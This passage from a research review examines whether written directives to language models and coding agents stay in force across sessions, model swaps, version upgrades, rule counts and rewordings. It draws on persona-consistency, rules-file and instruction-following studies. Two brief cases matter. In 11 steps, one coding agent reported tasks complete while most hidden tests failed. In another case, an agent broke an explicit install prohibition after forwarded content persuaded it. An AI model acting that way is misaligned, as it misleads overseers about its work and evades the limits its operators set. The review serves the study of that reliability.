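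Most of this evidence concerns what models write about themselves, and only a little concerns what they do. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave each software-testing agent one of nine personas, such as a methodical tester who types invalid input. They report that agents with the same persona explored an app in very similar ways, while agents with different personas took different routes.

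### Answers to the same factual questions

A persona can keep its general character while details such as its date of birth change. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested for such changes in eight persona systems, with ten personas from each. An automated interviewer asked ten background questions, such as the persona's year of birth and number of children, then 40 follow-up questions, each based on the earlier answers, and then the original ten again. In a separate test, the researchers asked the ten questions again in a new session. The table gives the share of answers that matched.

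| Persona system | How it produces the persona | Repeated in the same session | Repeated in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPersona | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Nemotron | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Descriptive Persona | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.95 | 0.79 |
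| OpenCharacter | Model with extra training | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Character.ai | Commercial service | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Consistent LLM | Model with extra training | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The systems that scored 0.92 and 0.31 used different models, so the gap between them does not show that one persona text is three times as reliable as another. The five systems that supply the persona as text all ran on Gemini 3 Flash and scored between 0.79 and 0.92 in a new session. Consistent LLM, which scored 0.31, is a separate model trained to keep to a persona. It often gave irrelevant replies, and only 20% of its answers in the main interview were substantive. Two irrelevant answers are unlikely to match, so its low score reflects poor conversation as well as an unstable identity.

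Comparing the table's columns suggests that staying in one session has two opposing effects. Nemotron, Descriptive Persona and Twin 2K 500 did better within one session, where they could repeat earlier answers still in the context. The three systems at the bottom of the table did worse there than in a new session, even though they could also see their earlier answers. A long interrogation seems to have made them less stable; one persona, for example, changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944.

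Kim and colleagues also repeated the new-session test without random sampling and with the questions in a different order. DeepPersona rose to 0.95, but OpenCharacter fell to 0.40 and Consistent LLM to 0.15. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed. Still, the result shows that randomness was not the main reason for the disagreement in OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, and that question order can affect the answers.

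Some disagreement between sessions is probably inevitable when a text leaves a fact open. If a persona does not mention children, each new session has to make up an answer, and the answers may differ. A smaller test, with one persona per system, supports this explanation. Under detailed questioning about a single subject, personas with broad, structured profiles were generally more consistent, while some others invented details and later contradicted them. The wholesale firm's email directive similarly leaves the status of the haulage subsidiary open.

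### Why all these results can be true

The three main studies differ in what they count as alike. McMillan scored each function as a success or a failure and compared the results with perfect compliance. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues scored a whole piece of writing at once, so a sentence or two out of character had little effect on the score. They also compared the variation between conversations with the much larger differences between personas. Kim and colleagues required two specific answers to match, whether or not the persona determined what the answer should be.

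A simple calculation shows how much this choice can affect the result. Suppose that half of a large set of coding sessions have the "// @tracked" rule and half do not, and that each session produces 15 functions. With the rule, every function has an independent 67.7% chance of carrying the comment, and without it the chance is zero. If a researcher gives each session a single score, the share of its functions that carry the comment, then the rule explains about 94% of the variance in those scores. If the researcher scores the functions one at a time, it explains about 51%. And only about 0.3% of the sessions with the rule have the comment on all 15 functions, which is the pass^k measure with k = 15. (Real sessions differ more than this because their tasks differ, so the 94% would be lower in practice.)

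The right measure depends on what the directive is for. If a firm wants its support chatbots to sound patient, a few brisk sentences do little harm, and the similarity that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found between conversations is encouraging. The email directive has to hold for every message, so McMillan's way of counting is right for it. The 67.7% figure does not apply, however, because that rule required the agent to add something to its work each time, whereas the email directive forbids an action. An agent that forgets the email directive breaks it only if the task also gives the agent a reason to write to someone outside the company.

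## Does the same directive work on another model or a later version?

A directive often keeps its effect on another model, but two models can respond to the same sentence in opposite ways. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents an identical 278-word rules file without noticing that two of its rules would conflict on the tasks. Three agents followed the task as written, but the fourth followed the other rule and lost about a third of its score.

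### One rules file and four coding agents

The agents extended small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Each application had a three-step task. Before any agent ran, Dhuri wrote hidden tests of the behaviour the task text required. The agents worked with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Claude Code completed all 20 applications, and the other agents completed about 12 each.

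| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

The clash was about idempotency, which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. For example, a program might ask a server for an access key, lose the reply, ask again and end up with two keys. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to its request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Dhuri's file required this label for "any handler that can be retried (webhooks, payment calls)". A handler is the code that answers one kind of request, and a webhook is an automatic message from another program.

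A task might call for a handler to issue access keys but not mention idempotency. If the rule covers only the two examples in brackets, the handler needs no label, but if they are illustrations, it needs one, because a program can retry almost any request. The file's line for ambiguous cases supported both readings, since agents were to choose the strictest reading consistent with the task and also not to "invent scope". Another line required them to implement exactly what each task asked.

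Codex CLI took the strict reading and wrote handlers that required the label. It also wrote its own tests and correctly reported that they passed. The hidden tests followed the task text and never sent a label, so most failed. The second and third steps of each task built on the same code and had the same problem. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

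The model's score fell on 6 of 12 applications, and its messages mention the extra requirement in all six. It passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so this rule, rather than the mere presence of a file, probably caused the drop.

The 67.7% is a poor measure of code quality. Dhuri wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, and where the file and a task disagreed, he tested for what the task required. If he had tested for the strict reading of the file, Codex CLI would probably have scored highest and the other three would have failed. He accepts that the strict reading is defensible from the file's text.

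He also ran each combination of agent, application and file only once. One unusual run is unlikely to explain the loss, since he tested six separate applications, but the plausible range is still 11 to 53 percentage points, and nobody knows how often Codex CLI would read the line the same way again. Each agent pairs a different model with a different harness, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the harness produced the strict reading.

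### How ambiguity lets models diverge

When a directive leaves a question open, a model's training influences how the model behaves there. Two models can therefore both follow the directive as written and still behave differently on anything it doesn't specify.

Testing on a single model can hide this. Suppose model A treats the wholesale firm's haulage subsidiary as inside the company in a share a of sessions, and model B does so in a share b. Two independent sessions of model A agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², while a session of A and a session of B agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, sessions of the same model agree 82% of the time and sessions of different models only 18%. The firm could run model A for months, conclude that its directive was clear, and discover the difference only after switching to model B.

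*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) tested whether writing more detailed prompts reduces the differences between models. The study used 60 writing tasks, such as a five-day travel guide to Tokyo, in Chinese, English and Japanese. It presented each task in four ways: as a short request; as a structured text that also set out the purpose, audience, timing, setting, method, quantities and tone; as the same structured details in raw JSON (a data format for programs); and as a short request that a model had expanded automatically. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-max and Kimi each answered every version, giving 2,160 outputs.

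A judge model rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it matched what the user wanted, and Peng calculated the standard deviation of the three models' scores on each task. In Chinese, the average standard deviation fell from 0.655 with the short request to 0.454 with the handwritten structured text, so the models' scores came closer together. In English it hardly changed (0.481 to 0.496), and in Japanese it rose from 0.459 to 0.722.

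Peng ran the structured prompts at temperature zero and the short requests at 0.7, which adds random variation. Despite this advantage, the extra detail in the structured prompts did not reliably make the models more alike. The scores are a rough guide, partly because the judge applied different standards to the two kinds of prompt. Structured prompts gave it a list of requirements to check, but with short requests, what the user wanted had to be inferred. The judge was also DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models it was judging.

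The three models' overall quality scores in English were most similar when the models received raw JSON (standard deviation 0.464), but that condition also had the lowest average score, 2.3 out of 5.

Neither experiment shows that detail is useless. A sentence stating that the subsidiary counts as inside the company would close that gap. But each added rule can clash with the others, as Dhuri's did. An author who tests on one model will find only the clashes that appear on that model.

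### Clear directives with unequal effects

A directive may influence one model more than another even when both interpret it the same way, as McMillan's comparison of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a company replaces the model behind an agent and reloads the same persona and memory. They wrote a short persona of a compliance-minded office assistant, whose principles included "pressure is a signal, not a command", and a memory of three times it had refused to cut corners. They gave both texts to GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They then had each model make multiple-choice decisions in 12 regulated fields and challenged each decision in a follow-up message.

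The researchers also ran the same models without the persona and memory but kept the rules for each task. Adding the persona and memory raised Gemma's final compliance from 91.2% to 97.1%, moving it from last place to first. It had no detectable effect on GLM (down 0.2 points) or DeepSeek (up 1.2 points). The gap between the most and least compliant model was about 3 points in both conditions, so sharing a persona and memory did not make the three models more alike.

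With the texts in place, swapping GLM for Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, swapping DeepSeek for Gemma changed it by 2.5, and swapping GLM for DeepSeek changed it by only 0.7. The first two changes were larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same model, which were all under 1 point. Still, these effects are small, and the models nearly always complied. The evidence for the 2.5-point change is thin because its margin of error almost reaches zero and the study did not correct for testing many differences. All 5,760 runs came from variations on 12 scenarios. The study compared average rates, so GLM and DeepSeek could still be breaking the rules in different scenarios.

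Kang and colleagues also tested whether another directive could repair the effects of a swap. It stated that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity, values and experience had not, and instructed the model to return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. The directive did not detectably change compliance in any of the three models.

Before each scenario in the study, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model promised strong compliance in every run, even without the persona, but their later decisions differed. So when people move a persona text from one chatbot to another and ask the new one whether it is still the same character, a "yes" is weak evidence.

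Broad character seems to carry over better than exact rules. In the persona experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the choice of model and the version of the text together accounted for only about 3% of the variance in the raters' scores. However, the personas contrasted so strongly that even this small share could include changes a regular user would notice.

### Prompts tuned for one model

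Most research on moving prompts between models concerns prompts that software has tuned for a high score. The results look contradictory until one checks what each study compared. Let Q(B, p) be model B's score with prompt p, let p_A be a prompt tuned for model A, and let p_B be one tuned for B. Then

Q(B, p_A) − Q(B, baseline)

is the benefit that model B gets from the borrowed prompt, and

Q(B, p_A) / Q(B, p_B)

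is the share of the score with its own tuned prompt that it keeps. If B scores 60 with an ordinary prompt, 66 with A's prompt and 72 with its own, the borrowed prompt helps and is still clearly second best.

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts reused from another model with prompts tuned for the new one. It reports that the reused prompts often do substantially worse, and calls this "model drifting". To reduce the loss, the researchers tune prompts for both models on a small set of tasks, learn how the pairs differ, and use that pattern to convert other prompts.

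Results are more mixed when a borrowed prompt is compared with a model's ordinary score. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested tuned prompts on other models solving the same chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%. But the prompt tuned for Flash Lite, which had helped its own model most, made five other models worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports results from swapping system prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. The borrowed prompts mostly made no difference or did harm, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. A prompt that transferred well from one model to another did not necessarily transfer well in the opposite direction.

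A plausible explanation is that tuning fits a prompt to one model's mistakes, and another model makes different mistakes. If so, an ordinary directive such as "never send email outside the company" may transfer better than these prompts, because nobody has tuned it to one model's mistakes. None of these experiments tested that directly.

Some tuned prompts transfer well to other models. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used sets of system prompts designed to make creative writing more varied. When the researchers moved the prompts to two larger models, all six measures of diversity and novelty improved on both. However, the results came from one dataset, and the prompts had a broad stylistic goal with no single right answer.

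Words that are redundant in a prompt for one model can be necessary for another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what one model needed. The shortened prompts usually still worked on the five other models tested, but one prompt, shortened using Qwen 2.5 32B, failed on all five at temperature zero.

An author also cannot rely on one model to choose the best wording for others. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier result in which models' rankings of the same prompts had a Kendall's W of 0.238, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. It also cites a 2024 study by Voronov and colleagues, which found that the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models of the same family.

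### Long specifications

Documents much longer than a directive can fail more severely. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write specifications for a program that converts Oracle database scripts to PostgreSQL, another database system. Amazon's Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, and Google's Gemini wrote one of about 193. The researchers then swapped some of the specifications between agents, had the agents build the program from them, and tested the results on 1,802 scripts.

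| Agent building the program | Valid SQL with its own specification | With another agent's specification | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 33.7% | 43.5% (Gemini's) | 1.29 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.5% | 43.4% (Kiro's) | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 45.5% | 0% and 2.3% in two runs (Kiro's) | 0 and 0.05 |

Kiro did better with Gemini's short specification than with its own, while Gemini almost completely failed with Kiro's. When Gemini first rewrote Kiro's specification in its own form, its rate of valid SQL recovered to 43.6%, so the knowledge in the document was usable, and its presentation seems to have been part of the problem. But the same step lowered Copilot's rate from 43.4% to 14.1%.

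Gemini failed in both runs, but so differently that Grynets and colleagues are only partly right to call the failure replicated. In the first run, the words in the converted scripts largely matched the expected ones (a score of 0.68 out of 1), while in the second they hardly matched at all (0.035). Such different failures under the same conditions suggest that chance played a large role, and the researchers repeated none of the other pairings. A 1,597-line plan also gives an agent far more to misinterpret than a one-page directive, so these figures are a reason for caution about portability in general but can't be used to estimate how often short directives fail.

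### When the version changes

A new version of a model has different weights, so a directive that worked on the old version may not work on the new one, even if the product keeps its name. Kang and colleagues trace this concern to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who showed in 2023 that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between versions of the same service. A user could paste in the same text and get different behaviour.

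In a recent experiment, Dhuri planned to run Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol, but his command did not name a model, so the software used its default, GPT-6.1 Sol. He discovered this from the tool's session files. In the same experiment, Gemini CLI recorded two different models within the same step in 62 of its 111 steps, and OpenCode recorded only the general name "deepseek-chat", not the version it referred to. Anyone who wants to know whether a directive still works should therefore record the exact model and the harness version with the result, because an upgrade can change both, as it did in McMillan's test of Opus 4.7.

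In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried to establish which parts of an old prompt need rewriting. They divide a prompt into its meaning, the structure it requires of the output, and the provider's conventions. In the wholesale firm's case, "never send email outside the company" is meaning, a requirement to log each blocked message in fixed fields is structure, and the provider's recommended tags or position for instructions are conventions. Their software keeps the meaning word for word and searches for versions of the other parts that suit the new model. It rejects any version that produces unreadable output, and returns to the last working prompt if the new one does clearly worse on a separate set of examples.

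The Amazon researchers tested this on the extraction of facts such as screen size or colour from product listings. On three of Amazon's Nova models, translated text-only prompts scored 76.5%, 76.3% and 77.9% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong answers. Untranslated prompts scored 75.1%, 74.8% and 77.5%. Leaving the prompt alone therefore lowered the score by at most about 1.5 points, a modest loss given the paper's opening warning that upgrades frequently break deployed systems.

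Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that meaning transfers reliably and formatting needs adjustment. The small losses are consistent with this, but the scores compare whole prompts, so they don't separately measure how well the meaning transferred. Extracting a screen size also gives a model no reason to depart from its instructions, whereas an unpaid invoice might.

Notes that an agent writes for itself may be less portable than records with fixed fields. Kang and colleagues describe a study by Goyal and Ray of four memory formats during a model upgrade. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably, but with compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points depending on the direction of the move. If a firm keeps its directive in a file and lets the agent store clarifications in its notes, the directive may therefore survive an upgrade better than the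 clarifications.

A new version can also score better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled. Suppose the old version handled 90 of 100 test emails correctly and the new one handles 92. The new version may have fixed eight old failures and broken six cases that used to work. Engineers call the broken cases negative flips, and finding them requires running each version several times and comparing the results case by case.

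Small changes in the overall rate take many trials to detect. If compliance falls from 95% to 92%, the standard error of the measured difference with n independent trials of each version is

√((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / n)

The sample size has to be about 520 for a 3-point fall to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. The wholesale firm could easily run that many simulated emails, but someone who tries an old custom instruction in a new chatbot a dozen times would notice only a large change.

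## Do brevity and wording decide whether a directive is followed?

Brevity and wording can both matter, but the number of rules has a clearer effect than the number of words. Each added rule is another one the model can fail to follow, while adding text around a single rule has made little measurable difference. Rewording a rule changes the outcome on a minority of tasks, and newer models are generally less sensitive to rewording than older ones.

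A directive can be called short because it has few words, contains only one rule or covers a narrow range of situations. "Never send email outside the company" is short in all three senses. "Protect the company's confidential information" also has few words and one rule, but it is much more general, because the model has to work out what it means for emails, shared files and everything else. A 300-word version of the email rule that defined "the company" and gave examples would be long but would still contain only one rule.

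The best evidence on length is McMillan's finding that compliance with one rule did not detectably change between files of 25 and 500 lines. *AGENTIF* (2025), however, reports that performance generally declines as instructions get longer. It tests models on instructions from agent applications, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. Longer instructions may also contain more constraints or harder ones, so the extra words may not have caused the decline.

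### Many rules at once

Researchers usually test the effect of the number of rules by giving a model a list of rules that a program can check, asking for one piece of work, and repeating this with longer lists. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models this way in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, with up to 500 rules that each required a business report to include a particular word. With 500 rules, the best model included 68% of the words.

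*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes three patterns in those results. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a certain number of rules, then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined exponentially. At 150 to 200 rules, models broke later rules noticeably more often than early ones.

These models are now old. Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, repeated the test on 2026 models. Its blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, claims a roughly tenfold improvement. The claim comes from a vendor, and the test involves only fitting words into a report, a much narrower task than following a firm's house rules.

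Kutomanov's own experiment used even simpler rules, each of which replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. No rule was ambiguous or depended on another, and a program could check every replacement. From 2,958 requests, Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the text was packed as densely as possible with words to replace, this fell to 18 or 19. The difficulty therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

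Real rules files contain far fewer than 500 rules. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 679 files and extracted 25,532 rules after removing duplicates and fragments, about 38 per file. Nearly two thirds were facts about the project, such as where to find a key, which leaves about 13 per file on how the agent should work.

### The chance of following every rule

Even when a model follows each rule nearly every time, it may often break at least one of them. If failures are independent and rule i has a compliance rate of p_i, the chance of following all n rules is

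P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues report GPT-4o's success rates on single instructions in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). The table combines five of them, adding one at a time.

| Rule added | Success rate on its own | Chance of following all rules so far |
|---|---|---|
| Give the text a title | 100% | 100% |
| Include certain keywords | 98% | 98% |
| Avoid forbidden keywords | 95% | 93% |
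| Use bullet points as specified | 88% | 82% |
| Write a specified number of sentences | 73% | 60% |

If the failures are not independent, the final figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. It would be 54% if no answer broke two rules, and 73% if every other failure happened in an answer that also had the wrong number of sentences. The calculation also assumes that each rule's success rate stays the same when other rules are added, which the tests above suggest is optimistic.

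Rates of perfect compliance need careful interpretation for the same reason. Eliav, in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. According to Kutomanov, by 80 rules almost every answer from all five models broke at least one, and no format was best for every model. A model that followed each of 80 rules 94% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect answer less than 1% of the time, so this result is compatible with high compliance on each rule. Similarly, the best model in *AGENTIF* fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, which is roughly what 90% compliance on each of 12 constraints would give.

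The shape of the decline is less certain. Harada and colleagues found that the share of perfect answers fell steadily as the number of instructions rose to ten, and that this number alone predicted the share with an error of about 10%. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), instead describes abrupt changes (phase transitions). Multiplying fixed success rates gives a smooth curve, so an abrupt drop would suggest that the success rates for many instructions fall together once there are too many.

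The advice to use few rules therefore has good support when the author needs the model to follow all of them, but much less as a way to protect one important rule. If the wholesale firm deletes ten formatting rules, its agents have fewer rules to break, but they may be just as likely to email a customer. To find out, the firm would have to measure compliance with the email rule under both versions of the file.

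### Rewording a rule

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still follow an instruction when its wording changes. They started with 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. For each prompt, a model wrote three rephrasings, three versions with an extra but compatible requirement, and three with a slightly different task or limit.

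Their measure, reliable@k, is the share of tasks on which a model passes all k versions. It differs from pass^k, which is measured by repeating an identical prompt.

| Model | Original wording | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

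The last column overstates the effect of wording because six of the ten versions also changed what the model had to do. The middle columns give a fairer comparison. GPT-5 failed at least one rephrasing of 5.7% of the tasks it passed in the original wording, compared with 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even these figures may be slightly too high, since a model can respond differently to identical text.

Some tasks were difficult in any wording. GPT-5 passed all four wordings 90.4% of the time, but it would have done so only 85% of the time if it had failed independently on each wording at its usual rate.

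Small changes in a requirement can also affect whether a model follows it. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3 8B, raising a limit from 600 words to 610 could make the model fail many tasks it had passed.

Asking a model which wording it will follow doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues had two Qwen models rate their confidence in following each prompt from 0 to 9. The ratings had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52, where AUROC measures how well they separate successes from failures and 0.5 is chance. An author who wants a robust directive should therefore test several paraphrases on real tasks. But these results come from single requests about the form of an answer, and wording may matter more or less for a prohibition that an agent has to follow throughout a task such as collecting unpaid invoices.

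### General rules and specific rules

A short, general directive can have a large effect if it states clearly when it applies and what to do. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. For example, a file might ask for messages with "print" when all the existing code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project, and only 4.2% of their choices followed the existing code.

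Xu and Wu then added one 34-word sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the code whenever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%. The sentence did not mention any of the 16 kinds of convention in the experiment, which included how to store money and how to signal errors.

The same generality could cause trouble elsewhere. In all of these projects, the file was wrong and the code was right. But a team may write a rule because it wants to change its code, as in some of the projects that Ghimire and Damian studied. An agent that followed Xu and Wu's sentence in such a project would continue the old practice.

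A model can also follow a vague directive over a specific one. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was told generally to be resourceful and specifically not to install a particular tool. It violated the prohibition after receiving forwarded content that made the general instruction seem more relevant. A single incident can't show how often such conflicts end this way, but it is a reason to state which instruction has priority.

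To make a directive clearer, an author might instead replace a general description with an example. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this in a program whose six existing parts all used the opposite convention from the one the researchers wanted. Agents adopted the new convention in 59 of 60 runs when a written rule gave it priority, in 38 of 60 when they had a code example, and in none without guidance. The example's effect depended heavily on the model. For the format of identifiers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example in all 15 runs, while GPT-6 Sol followed it in all 15. Sonnet followed the written rule in 15 runs and Sol in 14, so the rule was much more portable in this case.

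Condensing a long text into general patterns can keep much of its value, at least for some purposes. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, reduced the autobiographies of 14 historical people to descriptions of about 5,000 words each, then tested whether models could predict how the people would respond to new situations. The descriptions recovered most of the benefit of the source text with about one twenty-fifth of the length. They helped most when a question required interpretation and could interfere when it required a specific fact. But Gulaya was evaluating his own system with model judges, the descriptions were much longer than a compact directive, and the study measured prediction, not compliance. (Training a model on a single general principle is a different method, which a later section covers.)

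### Do rules files help agents finish their work?

A model can follow a directive perfectly without doing its main task any better. In *Precedent or Intent?*, 238 of 240 runs passed the tests that checked whether the program worked, including nearly all of the runs that ignored the convention. We therefore cannot tell from studies of task success whether agents comply with directives.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less well-known projects that already had rules files. They compared runs with no rules file, an AI-written one, and, for the 138 tasks, the developers' own.

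On those 138 tasks, the agents succeeded 59.6% of the time on average without a file, 57.8% with an AI-written one and 62.0% with the developers' file. Neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect compared with no file, but the gap of about 4 percentage points between the two kinds was significant. (The paper's introduction gives this gap as 7%, which is the relative difference.) AI-written files raised costs by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and developers' files raised them by nearly 20%.

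The agents acted on the files but still did not improve. They ran more tests and read more of the code when they had a file. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Some of that difference probably reflects which projects use uv, but the increase in testing comes from comparing the same tasks with and without a file. Following many of the instructions seems to have taken time without helping to solve the problem.

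Length made no clear difference to success or cost, although the developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. Whether the information was available elsewhere mattered more. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, AI-written files improved success by 2.7% on average. They recommend including only instructions that the agent could not find in the project. That advice fits their results, though they did not test a file written to follow it.

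*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. It attributes failures to a lack of implementation skill, which a description of the project can't supply. Ghimire and Damian mention two more favourable results: in one study, AGENTS.md files reduced agents' running time and output, and in another, an architecture document made a model's code conform better to the intended design. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* notes that the study of running time did not control for how the information reached the agent. Finishing sooner or matching a design also doesn't mean that an agent solves more tasks.

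Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code 58 tasks that it had previously solved in one or two of three attempts. It solved 50.0% of them without a rules file and 56.9% to 63.8% with one, depending on which of seven kinds it was given. Randomly chosen files did as well as expert-written ones, and even a file with its sentences in random order seemed to help. The researchers suggest that any plausible set of rules makes the agent more careful.

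The evidence for this explanation is weak. None of the seven files individually scored significantly higher than no file. The researchers rely on all seven having scored higher, but they compared every file with the same single set of runs without rules, so an unusually low score in that set could have produced the whole pattern. When they ran the same tasks without rules three more times, the average was 60.3%, and only two of the seven files had scored higher than that.

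They also found that success did not decline as the number of rules increased from 0 to 50. This does not conflict with the tests of many simultaneous rules, because an agent can fix the bug while breaking half the rules in a file.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Zhang and colleagues' advice to prefer prohibitions comes from another experiment on task success. They removed one rule at a time from a file of 18 and reran 35 tasks. Removing any of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, while removing any of four positive instructions, such as "follow code style", raised it by more than 5 points. No other removal had an effect that large. The largest change was a 20-point drop after they removed the ban on refactoring (reorganising) unrelated code.

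Zhang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. With 35 tasks, a change of more than 5 points can mean just two tasks. The ban on refactoring was the only rule with a statistically significant effect, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. One of the three helpful prohibitions, the ban on new dependencies (outside software that a program needs), also did badly in another test. When the researchers added single rules to 17 tasks that the agent usually solved, this ban was among the worst, with four failures where chance alone would produce about two.

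The experiment also can't separate the effect of a rule's form from that of its content. Removing "Make minimal, targeted changes" lowered success by only 2.9 points, though it requires much the same behaviour as the ban on refactoring. A fair test would state one requirement as both a prohibition and a positive instruction, for example "never send email outside the company" and "send email only to company addresses", and compare how often agents complied.

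There is a little evidence on compliance itself. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal that gave models formatting rules alongside a second task of increasing difficulty. Compliance with the formatting rules fell by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for requirements at the end of an answer, but hardly fell for prohibitions. This may be because a model can often comply with a prohibition by doing nothing. However, GPT-4o included required keywords slightly more reliably (98%) than it avoided forbidden ones (95%), so prohibitions are not always followed more reliably.

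*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the opposite advice, that authors should use positive wording where possible. It bases this on psychological research about compliance and on work with models trained to follow written principles. Developers, however, tend to add prohibitions after an AI system makes a mistake, according to a study by Cai and colleagues that Ghimire and Damian cite. The study also found that code followed the rules more often after 160 rule updates, but it had no comparison group, so the improvement could have had other causes.

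*Think Before You Act* also recommends giving a reason for each rule. Zarzycki found that most authors do not. None of these experiments compares the same rule with and without its reason. McMillan's rule always came with a reason, so that study cannot show whether the reason helped.

The evidence on emphatic wording is indirect. Claude Code introduces instruction files with a notice in capitals that they override default behaviour, and Codex CLI does not. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI followed the outdated files more often, in 93.9% of its choices compared with 86.4% for Claude Code. This shows that an agent can follow a file consistently without such a notice, but not that emphasis is useless, because the two agents ran different models.

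## Does a directive lose force during a long session?

A directive can lose force during a long session even while it is still in the context, although the size of the effect varies widely with the model and the directive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this effect in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" for one and an order to be very happy for the other.

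After eight rounds, with one message from each side per round, the researchers returned to each round and replaced the message to the chatbot under test with a probe question, such as what it would do as a tourist in London. A program then scored the chatbot's answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

Researchers wrote 100 system prompts and ran 200 conversations between two chatbots, each given a prompt picked at random. Over eight rounds, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow the other chatbot's. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

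Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from the attention mechanism, which computes each new token from a weighted mix of the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share, π(t), can shrink as other text arrives. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token prompt would get 10% of it at token 500 and 1% at token 5,000. In one part of Llama 2 7B, π(t) instead stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. This "attention decay" occurred alongside the drift, but that does not prove the decay caused the drift.

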